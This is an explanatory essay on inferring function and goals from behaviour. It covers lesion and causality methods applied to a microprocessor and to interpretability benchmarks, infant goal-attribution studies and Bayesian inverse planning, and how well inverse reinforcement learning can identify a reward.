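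Another method, *Granger causality*, tests for influence between regions. It compares two forecasts of the activity in region Y, one based on Y's own past and another that also uses the past of region X. If adding X improves the forecast, researchers say that X "Granger-causes" Y. The name is misleading, since a falling barometer improves the forecast of a storm without causing it. On the chip, the method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But it wrongly showed two independent parts of the decoder communicating during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

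Finally, Jonas and Kording used *dimension reduction*, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time, then compared these with 25 signals they knew existed inside the chip. One pattern followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Finding these real features of the design is probably the best result in the study, but they could recognise the features only because they already had the list of 25 signals.

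### The Donkey Kong transistors

The results that look most like evidence of function came from removing parts, which neuroscientists call lesioning. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Jamming any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped just one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

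Donkey Kong came out in 1981, six years after the chip, so none of the 186 transistors could have been put there for that game, even though it would be natural to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

An invented example shows how a transistor with a general job can affect only one game. Suppose the transistor helps carry a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and jamming it stops the carry. The chip will then get 7 + 9 wrong (0111 + 1001 gives 0000 instead of 10000) but still get 2 + 3 right. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor's job is still to carry the one, which Space Invaders might need a minute later.

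The number of Donkey Kong transistors therefore depends on which other games the experimenter tries. If Jonas and Kording had run only Donkey Kong, they would have found at least 1,560. Adding a fourth game could shorten the list or leave it unchanged.

The general mistake is to infer what a part does from what breaks when someone removes it. If a system fails without a part, it needed that part for that task under those conditions. The failure doesn't show what the part contributes, which a causal-role account like Cummins's has to specify. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference may still do something, because the games may not have needed them during start-up, or the transistors may already have been on whenever it mattered.

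Others had raised this concern before Jonas and Kording. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues shooting metal particles at identical radios to find out which damaged parts caused which faults. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. Those with no picture all have a damaged video card, so she correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display anything, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

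*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a late-2026 paper on artificial neural networks, separates the questions of whether a system contains some information, whether it uses that information, and what role the information plays. The brightness tuning curves are evidence only that some transistors contain information about the screen. The lesions show that the chip uses certain transistors, but not how it uses them.

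### Was it a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the study showed. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016), Anthony Zador said it expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said aloud. Others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), he recalled hearing that the paper merely proved him "a bad experimentalist". He added that many colleagues accepted his criticism of every method except the one they used.

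In the same session, a graduate student objected that animals offer a much wider range of behaviour to test. If damage to one area spoils a monkey's reaching but not its grasping, the student argued, we learn something about that area. Jonas replied that the chip is Turing complete, meaning roughly that it can carry out any computation if it has enough memory, though he granted that this one had a limited set of behaviours. His reply arguably supports the student's objection, because three games are a tiny sample of what such a chip can do, and each game uses many of its circuits at once.

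Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They simulated only the start-up of each game, and they think lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled what code the chip was running. For example, one could write a program that only adds numbers and another that only copies them. Transistors whose removal stops the first program but not the second would mostly belong to the adding circuit. This would probably work well, but to write the programs, the observer would already have to know that the chip follows instructions and that "add" is one of them.

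In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) mainly object that Jonas and Kording were not testing a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. They point out that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is hardly behaviour, but they doubt that recording a whole game with a player would have helped much without such a hypothesis. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes, and how everything responds to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip meets those requirements.

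Their best example is the barn owl, which can find prey in the dark by sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could work out the direction by delaying the signals from each ear by various amounts and detecting which delays made them coincide. Researchers later looked for such a circuit in owls and largely found it. Without the proposal, they probably wouldn't have recognised the circuit from recordings. Gerbils, however, turned out to solve the same problem in a different way, so a proposal like this can guide the search for a circuit, but researchers still have to check whether the animal has it.

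This advice suits the owl better than the chip. An owl's hearing evolved for tasks like finding prey, but the chip isn't specifically for playing Donkey Kong, and the rules about barrels and ladders are in the game's program. As Terrence Sejnowski told Science News, a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Someone with a perfect account of what Donkey Kong requires might mistakenly look for a part of the chip that handles barrels. The chip's ability to run three quite different games when only the program changes is a better clue to its purpose.

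Sejnowski also objects that brains have a lot of redundancy, so one circuit can take over when another fails. This difference is real, but it makes lesions harder to interpret in a brain, because removing an important part may cause no visible deficit.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the need for hypotheses. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors have them. Similarly, once Freeth suspected an eclipse dial, he knew to look for a wheel with 223 teeth. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that data are necessary but not sufficient, so theorists try to predict a circuit's details from deeper principles. He also thinks it unfair to compare one group's attempt with what a whole field might achieve over decades.

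### Networks with a known answer

Perhaps the chip was the wrong kind of machine for testing these methods. In the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist argues that engineers deliberately separate the levels of a computer so that someone designing transistors needn't think about video games. Training adjusts all the parts of an artificial neural network together to improve its final output, much as learning changes a brain. The network's parts should therefore correspond more closely to things in the outside world than a chip's do, and the same methods do seem to reveal more about networks.

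But an explanation of an ordinary trained network may be convincing but wrong. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct account of the circuits in a real transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers have therefore built networks with known circuits, as Jonas and Kording had suggested. For *InterpBench* (2024), researchers convert a short program for a task such as counting or sorting into a transformer. They then train another transformer to do the same computation with the same parts, but with internal numbers more like those of an ordinary network.

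In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents complete access to 84 of these networks, which had 163 working parts in total. They also gave the agents examples of inputs and outputs and told them which parts mattered. For each part, an agent recorded its activity, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by altering the part and observing the effect. The best agent chose the correct role from five broad options for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. The agents' written descriptions of what each part did were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

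A different agent identified the overall task most often, getting it right for 83% of the networks. This is weaker evidence that it could infer function from internals, since the examples alone often reveal the task. On 31 of the networks, Khan and colleagues ran a general coding agent without their procedure, and it identified the task as often as the same language model did with the procedure. In four cases the coding agent never loaded the network, and in another twelve it only observed the network and didn't test anything by intervening.

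Most failures came in the testing. The agent that designed the best experiments, based on GPT-5.4, wrote code that crashed nearly half the time, while the one whose code ran most reliably designed weaker experiments. Newer models will presumably make fewer coding mistakes. A more familiar error appeared when Khan and colleagues tried three of the agents on ten parts of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, while it added three numbers. One agent got seven of the ten wrong, often because it took activity that merely went along with the answer to be producing it. The brightness transistors would have fooled it too. (Here the researchers had worked out the reference answers themselves, so the truth was less certain than in the built networks.)

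Knowing what to look for also helps in studying neural networks. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for locating a particular variable inside language models, such as a quantity a model might compute on the way to its answer. The best method was supervised, meaning that the researcher specifies the variable and the method searches for where the network represents it. Sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful features without being given any, did no better than using the raw activity of the network's units.

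Even good experiments may leave more than one acceptable answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks whose internals were fully visible. It found many different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible interpretations of a single circuit, all of which passed strict causal tests. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two lights is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check for "left without right" and "right without left", and accept either. The behaviour is the same, and if both descriptions also fit the internal activity and the effects of altering it, those tests cannot identify which algorithm the network uses.

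This complicates the scores on networks with known circuits, because an agent could lose marks for a valid description that differs from the builder's. It also means that complete access to the internals of even a tiny system is not enough to settle how it works. An observer can determine what a small network does by trying every input, but what the network is for may depend on facts outside it, as with the coin detector in Panama.

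## Infants and adults inferring the goal of a moving figure

A baby watching a cartoon circle sees only its movement and the scene around it. An observer can often infer a goal from these by assuming that the figure pursues its goals sensibly. Psychologists have tested whether infants make this assumption, and researchers have since expressed it mathematically in computer models.

### The circle that jumped over nothing

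In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed infants an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants got bored, which psychologists call habituation. Then they moved the rectangle out of the way and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

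The infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path, even though babies generally look longer at things they haven't seen before. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that the straight path didn't revive their interest at all. A control group had seen the same jumps with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked equally long at both test scenes, so the jump over empty space was not simply more interesting to watch.

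Gergely and Csibra explain this by a *principle of efficient action*, which they also call the principle of rational action. Observers expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. The principle links an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, so someone who knows two of these can work out the third. In the jumping study, the infants knew the goal and could see that the obstacle had gone, so they expected a straight path. In another study, a small ball slipped through a gap in a barrier, and a large ball, too big for the gap, went around. Both then left the screen. Twelve-month-olds apparently inferred from the detour that the large ball was trying to catch the small one, although they hadn't seen a catch. Infants who saw a jump and its goal could also infer a hidden obstacle.

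None of this requires the infant to think that the circle has a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) uses the chicken that crossed the road to distinguish two kinds of explanation. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state. Adults describe the circles in the second way, but Gergely and Csibra think that one-year-olds need only the first.

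### Other explanations for the looking times

*Goal attribution without agency cues*, a 1999 paper by Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, argues from three experiments that infants can attribute a goal to a figure without signs that it moves by itself, and that they apply a principle to whatever it fits. Csibra's *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) reports that even infants of that age could attribute goals to an inanimate object, and concludes that the most important sign of a goal is variation in behaviour.

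Another possibility is that infants understand other people's goals through their own experience of reaching for things. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) object that this view doesn't explain how infants come to understand their own goals, and that infants seem to understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier.

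Infants may not need to see an agent show a preference by choosing one object over another to infer its goal. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that after an agent took an efficient detour to an object, infants expected it to keep approaching that object even when a new one appeared, though it had never had the chance to choose between them. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, reports that inefficient action can prevent infants of 7 to 12 months from seeing a goal. In one study it describes, infants of 6 to 8 months looked longer at an arm that moved objects unnecessarily before reaching its target than at one that snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

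Critics have long complained that looking-time studies are small and noisy. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies concerned agents and others physical events, such as an unsupported ball that didn't fall. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at expected events with a new appearance than at the last event before the test. Habituating infants, rather than showing them a fixed number of repetitions, strengthened their response to new appearances but not to unexpected events, which suggests that surprise at unexpected events isn't just a reaction to new sights.

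The surprise effect is fairly small (0.29 standard deviations), and one of two statistical tests suggested that journals had favoured studies that found it. The average also can't show that infants in any particular study were thinking about efficiency. The control group with the misplaced rectangle is better evidence of that. Southgate and Csibra report that Wagner and Carey's *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* replicated and extended the chasing result.

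### Running a plan backwards

The principle of efficient action says which path a sensible agent would take, but not how much an observer should conclude from one step, or what to make of a step in the wrong direction. *Inverse planning* deals with both. The observer works out how an agent would probably act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the action to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write this as

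$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, and the term before it is the likelihood, which comes from a model of planning. An agent that always took the best route would give every other route a probability of zero, so a single stumble would rule out its true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore assume *noisy rationality*: better actions are exponentially more probable, but worse ones remain possible. If every step costs the same, the probability of an action is

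$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{-\beta \times \text{steps left after this action}}}{\text{sum of the same term over all available actions}}$$

The noise parameter β is zero for an agent that moves at random, and grows as the agent becomes more reliable.

Suppose a figure comes to a fork. Going left leaves 4 steps to A and 6 to B, while going right leaves 6 to A and 4 to B. With β = 1, the probability of going left if the goal is A is

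$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

If the goal is B, the probability that the figure goes left is about 0.12. An observer who starts with equal priors and sees the figure go left would give A a probability of 0.88. Seeing the same choice at a second fork of the same kind would raise this to about 0.98. With a prior of only 0.1, the probability of A would be about 0.45 after the first fork and 0.86 after the second. A noisier agent's choices are weaker evidence. With β = 0.5 and equal priors, the probability of A would be 0.73 after one fork and 0.88 after two.

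The inferred goal also depends on the routes the figure didn't take. Suppose the fork has a third path, a shortcut that leaves 2 steps to A and 6 to B. If the figure still goes left, the probability of A is only about 0.52, because a figure heading for A would probably have taken the shortcut. An observer who hadn't noticed the shortcut would still estimate 0.88.

*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, applied a model of this kind to a version of the jumping experiment. When the training paths went over an obstacle, the model gave the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one once the obstacle was removed. When the training paths curved even though there was no obstacle, it inferred a more complicated goal, such as reaching the other object by way of a particular point, and gave the two test paths about the same probability.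 These results match what both groups of infants did. They also suggest a slightly different reading of the control group, that those infants may have seen a goal but couldn't tell whether the jump was part of it.

Infants sometimes treat an odd method as part of the goal. In a study by Gergely and colleagues, a woman switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants copied the head-press a week later. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, most used their hands. With her hands occupied, she had an obvious reason to use her head, so the infants didn't need to suppose that the head-press mattered.

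### Aliens in a maze

Infants can't give numerical ratings, so Baker and colleagues tested their 2009 models on adults. They told 16 participants to expect videos of intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The alien was a dot on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with possible goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the way. Each video paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The experimenters varied the position of C, the alien's path and whether the wall had a gap, which gave 36 conditions and 99 different clips.

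The researchers compared four explanations of these ratings, which differ in how they account for a woman who is walking down a street and suddenly turns and runs the other way. In the first, she has one fixed goal, so the turn can only be treated as noise. In the second, goals can change, so she may have changed her mind. In the third, goals can include subgoals, so she may have been on her way to post a letter and is now going on to her real destination. The fourth involves no planning, and her goal is probably whatever she most recently moved towards.

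In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

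| Model | Goal while watching | Earlier goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule about the latest direction does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so most of those clips provide little evidence about whether people reason about plans. The model's advantage comes from a few clips in which the alien walked around the wall although it could have gone through the gap. Just past the wall, its latest steps were equally consistent with heading for A or B. People rated A about twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap. The rule can't reproduce this because it uses only the last step.

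The model with changing goals fits the first two experiments best, and the model with subgoals fits the third. Baker and colleagues also fitted the amount of noise separately for each experiment. They suggest that people choose the kind of goal to consider as well as the particular goal. This seems plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The freedom to choose is also risky, because with enough subgoals one can explain any path exactly, even an aimless one. The subgoal model guards against this by giving complicated goals a lower prior, so they are more probable only when a simple goal would leave much of the path to chance. A single detour on the way home from work may mean nothing, but if someone goes past the same shop whether they started from the office or the dentist, they probably meant to go there.

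The participants also had a good deal of information that a person watching a real stranger would have to supply for themselves. They were told in the instructions that the dots were intelligent and had goals, and in the first two experiments letters marked the places those goals might be.

### When the agent is mistaken

All four models assume that the alien knows where everything is. If it doesn't, it may behave exactly like an agent with a different goal, as Dennett's mouse does when it mistakes a cat for cheese.

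Suppose the coffee stall on the left side of a station and the tea stall on the right swapped places overnight, and a commuter turns left. An observer who assumes the commuter knows about the swap will use the calculation for the fork and get a probability of 0.88 that the commuter wants tea. But a commuter who wanted coffee and hadn't heard about the swap would also turn left.

The remedy is to infer the belief and the goal together:

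$$P(\text{goal, belief} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, belief}) \times P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the commuter still believes in the old layout, whichever drink they want. Then someone who wants coffee turns left with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.65, and someone who wants tea does so with probability 0.35. With equal priors, a left turn now makes coffee the better guess, at 0.65. More steps to the left hardly help, because the walk alone can't distinguish an informed tea drinker from a misinformed coffee drinker. The probability of coffee can therefore never exceed 0.7, the observer's initial confidence that the commuter believes in the old layout.

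Other evidence can show which explanation is more likely. If the commuter walked past a notice about the swap, the false belief becomes less likely. If they reach the left-hand stall, look puzzled and turn round, they probably wanted coffee. Baker and colleagues sketch a model in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to see, though they didn't test it in 2009.

Infants may take beliefs into account too. In one experiment in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, rabbits opened boxes in search of a toy that had been moved. Infants looked more at a rabbit that opened the new box (58% of their looking) when the rabbits knew where the toy was, and more at one that opened the old box (57%) when the rabbits wrongly believed it was still there. The preferences were modest and each group had about two dozen infants, but the preference reversed when only the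 rabbits' beliefs changed.

An observer can also use joint inference to learn about the world from an agent's behaviour. If a friend who knows the area is hungry and sets off down a side street, there is probably a good restaurant there. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, built a game around this idea. Players had to fetch a treasure chest, and might first need an amulet that only one of several wizards had. They could search for themselves or take a smaller penalty to watch another character, who knew where the amulets were but might want a different chest. Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people and excluded 16 with very low scores.

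How long people watched on each map correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that inferred the other character's goal and watched only when watching was worthwhile. On one map, people watched for about 3 steps, but they watched for 7 when the experimenters added two more wizards, which made the character's direction less informative about its goal. People tended to watch slightly longer than the model, possibly because they allowed for the last step being a mistake. The game doesn't test reasoning about false beliefs, since players knew that the other character was an expert.

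### Watching a robot that is still learning

A robot in training is a harder case than the commuter because it may not yet have learned what its actions lead to. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked people to describe what such robots were doing. Nine people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Then 34 others watched videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room without breaking vases and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table.

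The observers often distinguished what a robot wanted from what it knew. Early on, some thought a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, and one wasn't sure it had "any idea of a goal in mind". Such comments were rare by the last videos. Attributing early mistakes to ignorance or learning is reasonable, and better than inferring that the robot likes breaking vases.

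They also saw goals that nobody had programmed. One person thought the character on the ice wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though its reward included nothing for safety. Hilpert and colleagues present this as people projecting their own idea of the task. The mistake may be smaller than it sounds, because falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a character rewarded only for reaching the exit will learn to avoid holes anyway. The two goals would lead to different behavior if the holes were harmless.

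### Who writes the list of goals?

Computer scientists call the task in the first maze experiment *goal recognition*. The task is to choose, from a finite list of candidates, the goal that best explains the observed part of an agent's behaviour. Having a list makes this much easier than recovering a full reward function, since the program only has to compare a few possibilities.

Even with a list of possible goals, an observer needs to know how the agent would pursue each one. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home and walks east, which is an equally direct start towards work or the grocery. An observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes can't tell where they are going. But if this person always goes to the grocery through a park to the north, they are probably going to work. The paper's program learns from past journeys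 how an agent behaves when it has each goal. In a small grid world where the agent had favourite routes, it recognised the goal almost perfectly, while a program that was based on efficient routes scored between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. However, it needs examples of the agent pursuing every goal on the list, so it can't recognise a goal that the agent has never pursued before.

Language models can do some of this without such examples. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which arrangement of lettered blocks someone is building from the moves they make. In one case, the model narrowed 21 candidates to 8 after a single move. In another, it classed the move as consistent with every candidate and rated them all equally, which is right only if the move would be equally probable under each.

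A language model can also propose the hypotheses and possible actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model read about a woman called Alice and her workplace, then proposed 20 hypotheses about what food she prefers. At each step it suggested six things she might do and estimated how probable each was under every hypothesis. After Alice had made her choices, Bayes' rule favoured her true preferences, whereas a language model working without it did not. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to supply the actions a person could have taken instead. According to the paper, standard tests usually skip this step. In the example of the shortcut at the fork, leaving out one alternative can change the answer from 0.52 to 0.88.

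These lists still contain only goals that a person or model already has a description for, but other people's behaviour can suggest new ones. Someone who has never heard of refuse collection might see a neighbour wheel a full bin to the kerb at night and go back indoors, apparently having achieved nothing. If the neighbour seems sensible in other ways, and half the street puts bins out too, the observer has reason to think that something useful happens to bins left at the kerb. By assuming that people act efficiently, the observer can learn how the world works and discover a goal they couldn't have listed.

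Schachner and Carey (2013) note that people everywhere see dance and ritual, in which the movements aren't an efficient way to get anything. They propose that observers who can't find an outside goal for a movement take the movement itself to be the goal. This is a good explanation of a waltz, but an observer who applied it to the neighbour's trip to the kerb with the bins would mistake putting out the rubbish for a ritual. Brück thought archaeologists were making the same mistake about the past.

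## Recovering a reward function from behaviour, from a small grid to road routes

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer looks for a reward function rather than choosing from a list of candidate goals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could work out a controller's costs from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual form in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

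In one test, Ng and Russell used a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a reward in one corner. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its moves went astray. They calculated the best policy for this reward, then tried to recover the reward from the policy. Their observer has a lot of information: the layout of the grid, the 30% error rate, and the move the agent would make in every square, including squares it rarely enters.

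### When does a reward explain a policy?

A policy is optimal if no other move, in any square, leads to better prospects. Ng and Russell turn this into a condition on *R*, a list of 25 rewards, one for each square:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

$P_\pi$ is a table of probabilities. For each square, it gives the chance of landing in each of the 25 squares if the agent makes its observed move. $P_a$ gives the same chances for an agent that makes the move *a* everywhere, such as always going north. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The middle part of the formula is shorthand for an endless sum:

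$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R = R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$$

This adds the reward in the present square to the expected reward at each later step, with each step counting for less than the one before. The sum is the *value* of the square to an agent that follows the policy. Multiplying by $P_\pi - P_a$ compares the expected value of the next square under the observed move with that under *a*, and the first must never be lower. With three other moves in each of 25 squares, there are 75 inequalities.

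If every reward is zero, every value is zero too, and all 75 inequalities become 0 ≥ 0. So zero reward satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one move to another, so it might do exactly what the observer saw. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but more observation can't rule them out.

An invented example with two states shows how little the condition demands. A parrot has a lamp in its cage and two buttons. Each minute it presses one of them: the left button makes the next minute light, and the right button makes it dark. If the parrot always presses left, the condition reduces to

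$$R_{\text{light}} \ge R_{\text{dark}}$$

Rewards of 1 for light and 0 for dark fit. So do 100 and 99, 0 and −5, and 0 and 0.

### A margin and a penalty

Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with two rules of thumb. A good reward function should make the observed move beat the next best move by a wide margin, and it should be simple, with small rewards in few places. They also capped the size of each reward, since otherwise one could widen the margin for ever by multiplying everything by ten. A standard method, linear programming, then finds the rewards that maximise

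$$\sum_{s} \text{(margin over the next best move in } s) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{s} |R(s)|$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. As The Gradient explains, raising λ made the recovered reward function simpler. That suited the grid, whose true reward function was about as simple as possible, with one rewarded square out of 25.

The preference for simplicity came from Ng and Russell, though, and not from the agent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method amounts to using Bayes' rule with a prior under which most rewards are close to zero. On the parrot it does badly. Suppose light is really worth 1 and darkness 0, and the cap is 1. The margin is $R_{\text{light}} - R_{\text{dark}}$ in both states, so the program maximises

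$$2(R_{\text{light}} - R_{\text{dark}}) - \lambda(|R_{\text{light}}| + |R_{\text{dark}}|)$$

If λ is below 2, the inferred reward is 1 for light and −1 for dark, which would mean the parrot dislikes the dark as much as it likes the light. If λ is above 2, both inferred rewards are zero. The true rewards are among the best answers only when λ is exactly 2, where they tie with many others.

### What one environment leaves open

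Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) compare multiplying all the rewards by a positive number to switching from dollars to cents. Adding the same amount to every state's reward is like giving the agent a fixed income whatever it does. Neither change affects the agent's choices in any environment, so Amin and Singh regard the resulting functions as the same incentives in different units.

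They take more seriously the ambiguity that comes from watching the agent in only one place. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit every move in that maze. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route can show that it values *y*. In a further maze, the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *y* is within 4 steps and *x* is at least 11 away, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

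An observer who sees only an agent's journeys, and not its full policy, also learns little about the rewards in states the agent never visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the agent is optimal, those rewards can be almost anything that doesn't make going there worthwhile. If a woman never drives down Mill Lane on her way to work, she may hate it, or it may just be a little slower. A noisily rational driver would sometimes take Mill Lane, and with unlimited data, only states she cannot reach would go unobserved.

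Noise also helps because the frequency of worse choices shows how much worse they are. A parrot that always presses the left button reveals only that left is at least as good as the other option. If it presses left 88% of the time, and the noise parameter β is 1, the left button's reward must be 2 higher, as at the fork in the alien's path. The observer can recover the scale of the rewards this way only by assuming a value for β, because doubling every reward and halving β would give the same 88%.

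What noise can't remove is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number Φ for each state, and change the reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* like this:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel along the way. The agent gains γΦ(*s′*) on arriving in *s′* and loses Φ(*s′*) on the next step, which counts for γ times as much. In the end only −Φ for the starting state is left, and the agent can do nothing about that. Its choices therefore stay the same, however large the numbers. (Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.)

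For example, three different parrots all press left 88% of the time, whether the lamp is on or off, and all have a discount factor of 0.5.

- One parrot likes light. Each minute in the light is worth 4 and each minute in the dark is worth 0. A press affects only the next minute, which counts half, so left is ahead by 2.
- Another likes the left button, and gets 2 for pressing it, whatever happens afterwards.
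- The last likes a click. The switch clicks at once whenever the next minute is going to be light, and each click is worth 2.

With Φ equal to 4 in the light and 0 in the dark, shaping turns the first bird's reward function into the last bird's. Someone could watch one of these birds for years and learn its habits perfectly without knowing whether it wanted the light.

### Rewiring the lamp

Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can resolve much of this ambiguity. If the agent is noisily rational and the noise is known, an observer can recover its reward function up to a constant by watching it pursue the same rewards under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough.

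Suppose damaged wiring reverses the effect of a quarter of all presses, so that left brings light with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. For the light-loving bird, the advantage of pressing left halves to 1, and its share of left presses falls to 73%. Now suppose instead that the wiring is sound but the bird is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. The light-loving bird's advantage from pressing left is then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

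| What the parrot likes | Left presses at first | With faulty wiring | With more patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88% | 73% | 97% |
| The left button | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| The click | 88% | 73% | 88% |

Faulty wiring identifies a parrot that likes the button, but it doesn't distinguish a liking for light from a liking for clicks. No other rewiring would either, because shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under all environment dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same. This is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which covers rewards that depend on the state and the action, because the click depends on the action's outcome. Distinguishing the two would require changing the parrot's discount factor, or its patience, which is much harder than rewiring a lamp. Finding a second parrot with identical tastes and more patience would also be difficult.

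The environments also have to differ enough. If only one press in a hundred went wrong, the agent that values light would press left 87.7% of the time, and the agent that values the button would do so 88.1% of the time. Telling them apart with any confidence would take more than 20,000 presses.

According to Amin and Singh, an experimenter with complete control over the environments needs only a few of them to infer an agent's rewards, assuming the agent is optimal and the rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state, revealing which it prefers. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. Then, in every remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states,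 and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, this takes about 7 rounds to find the best, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to place the rest to within 1%.

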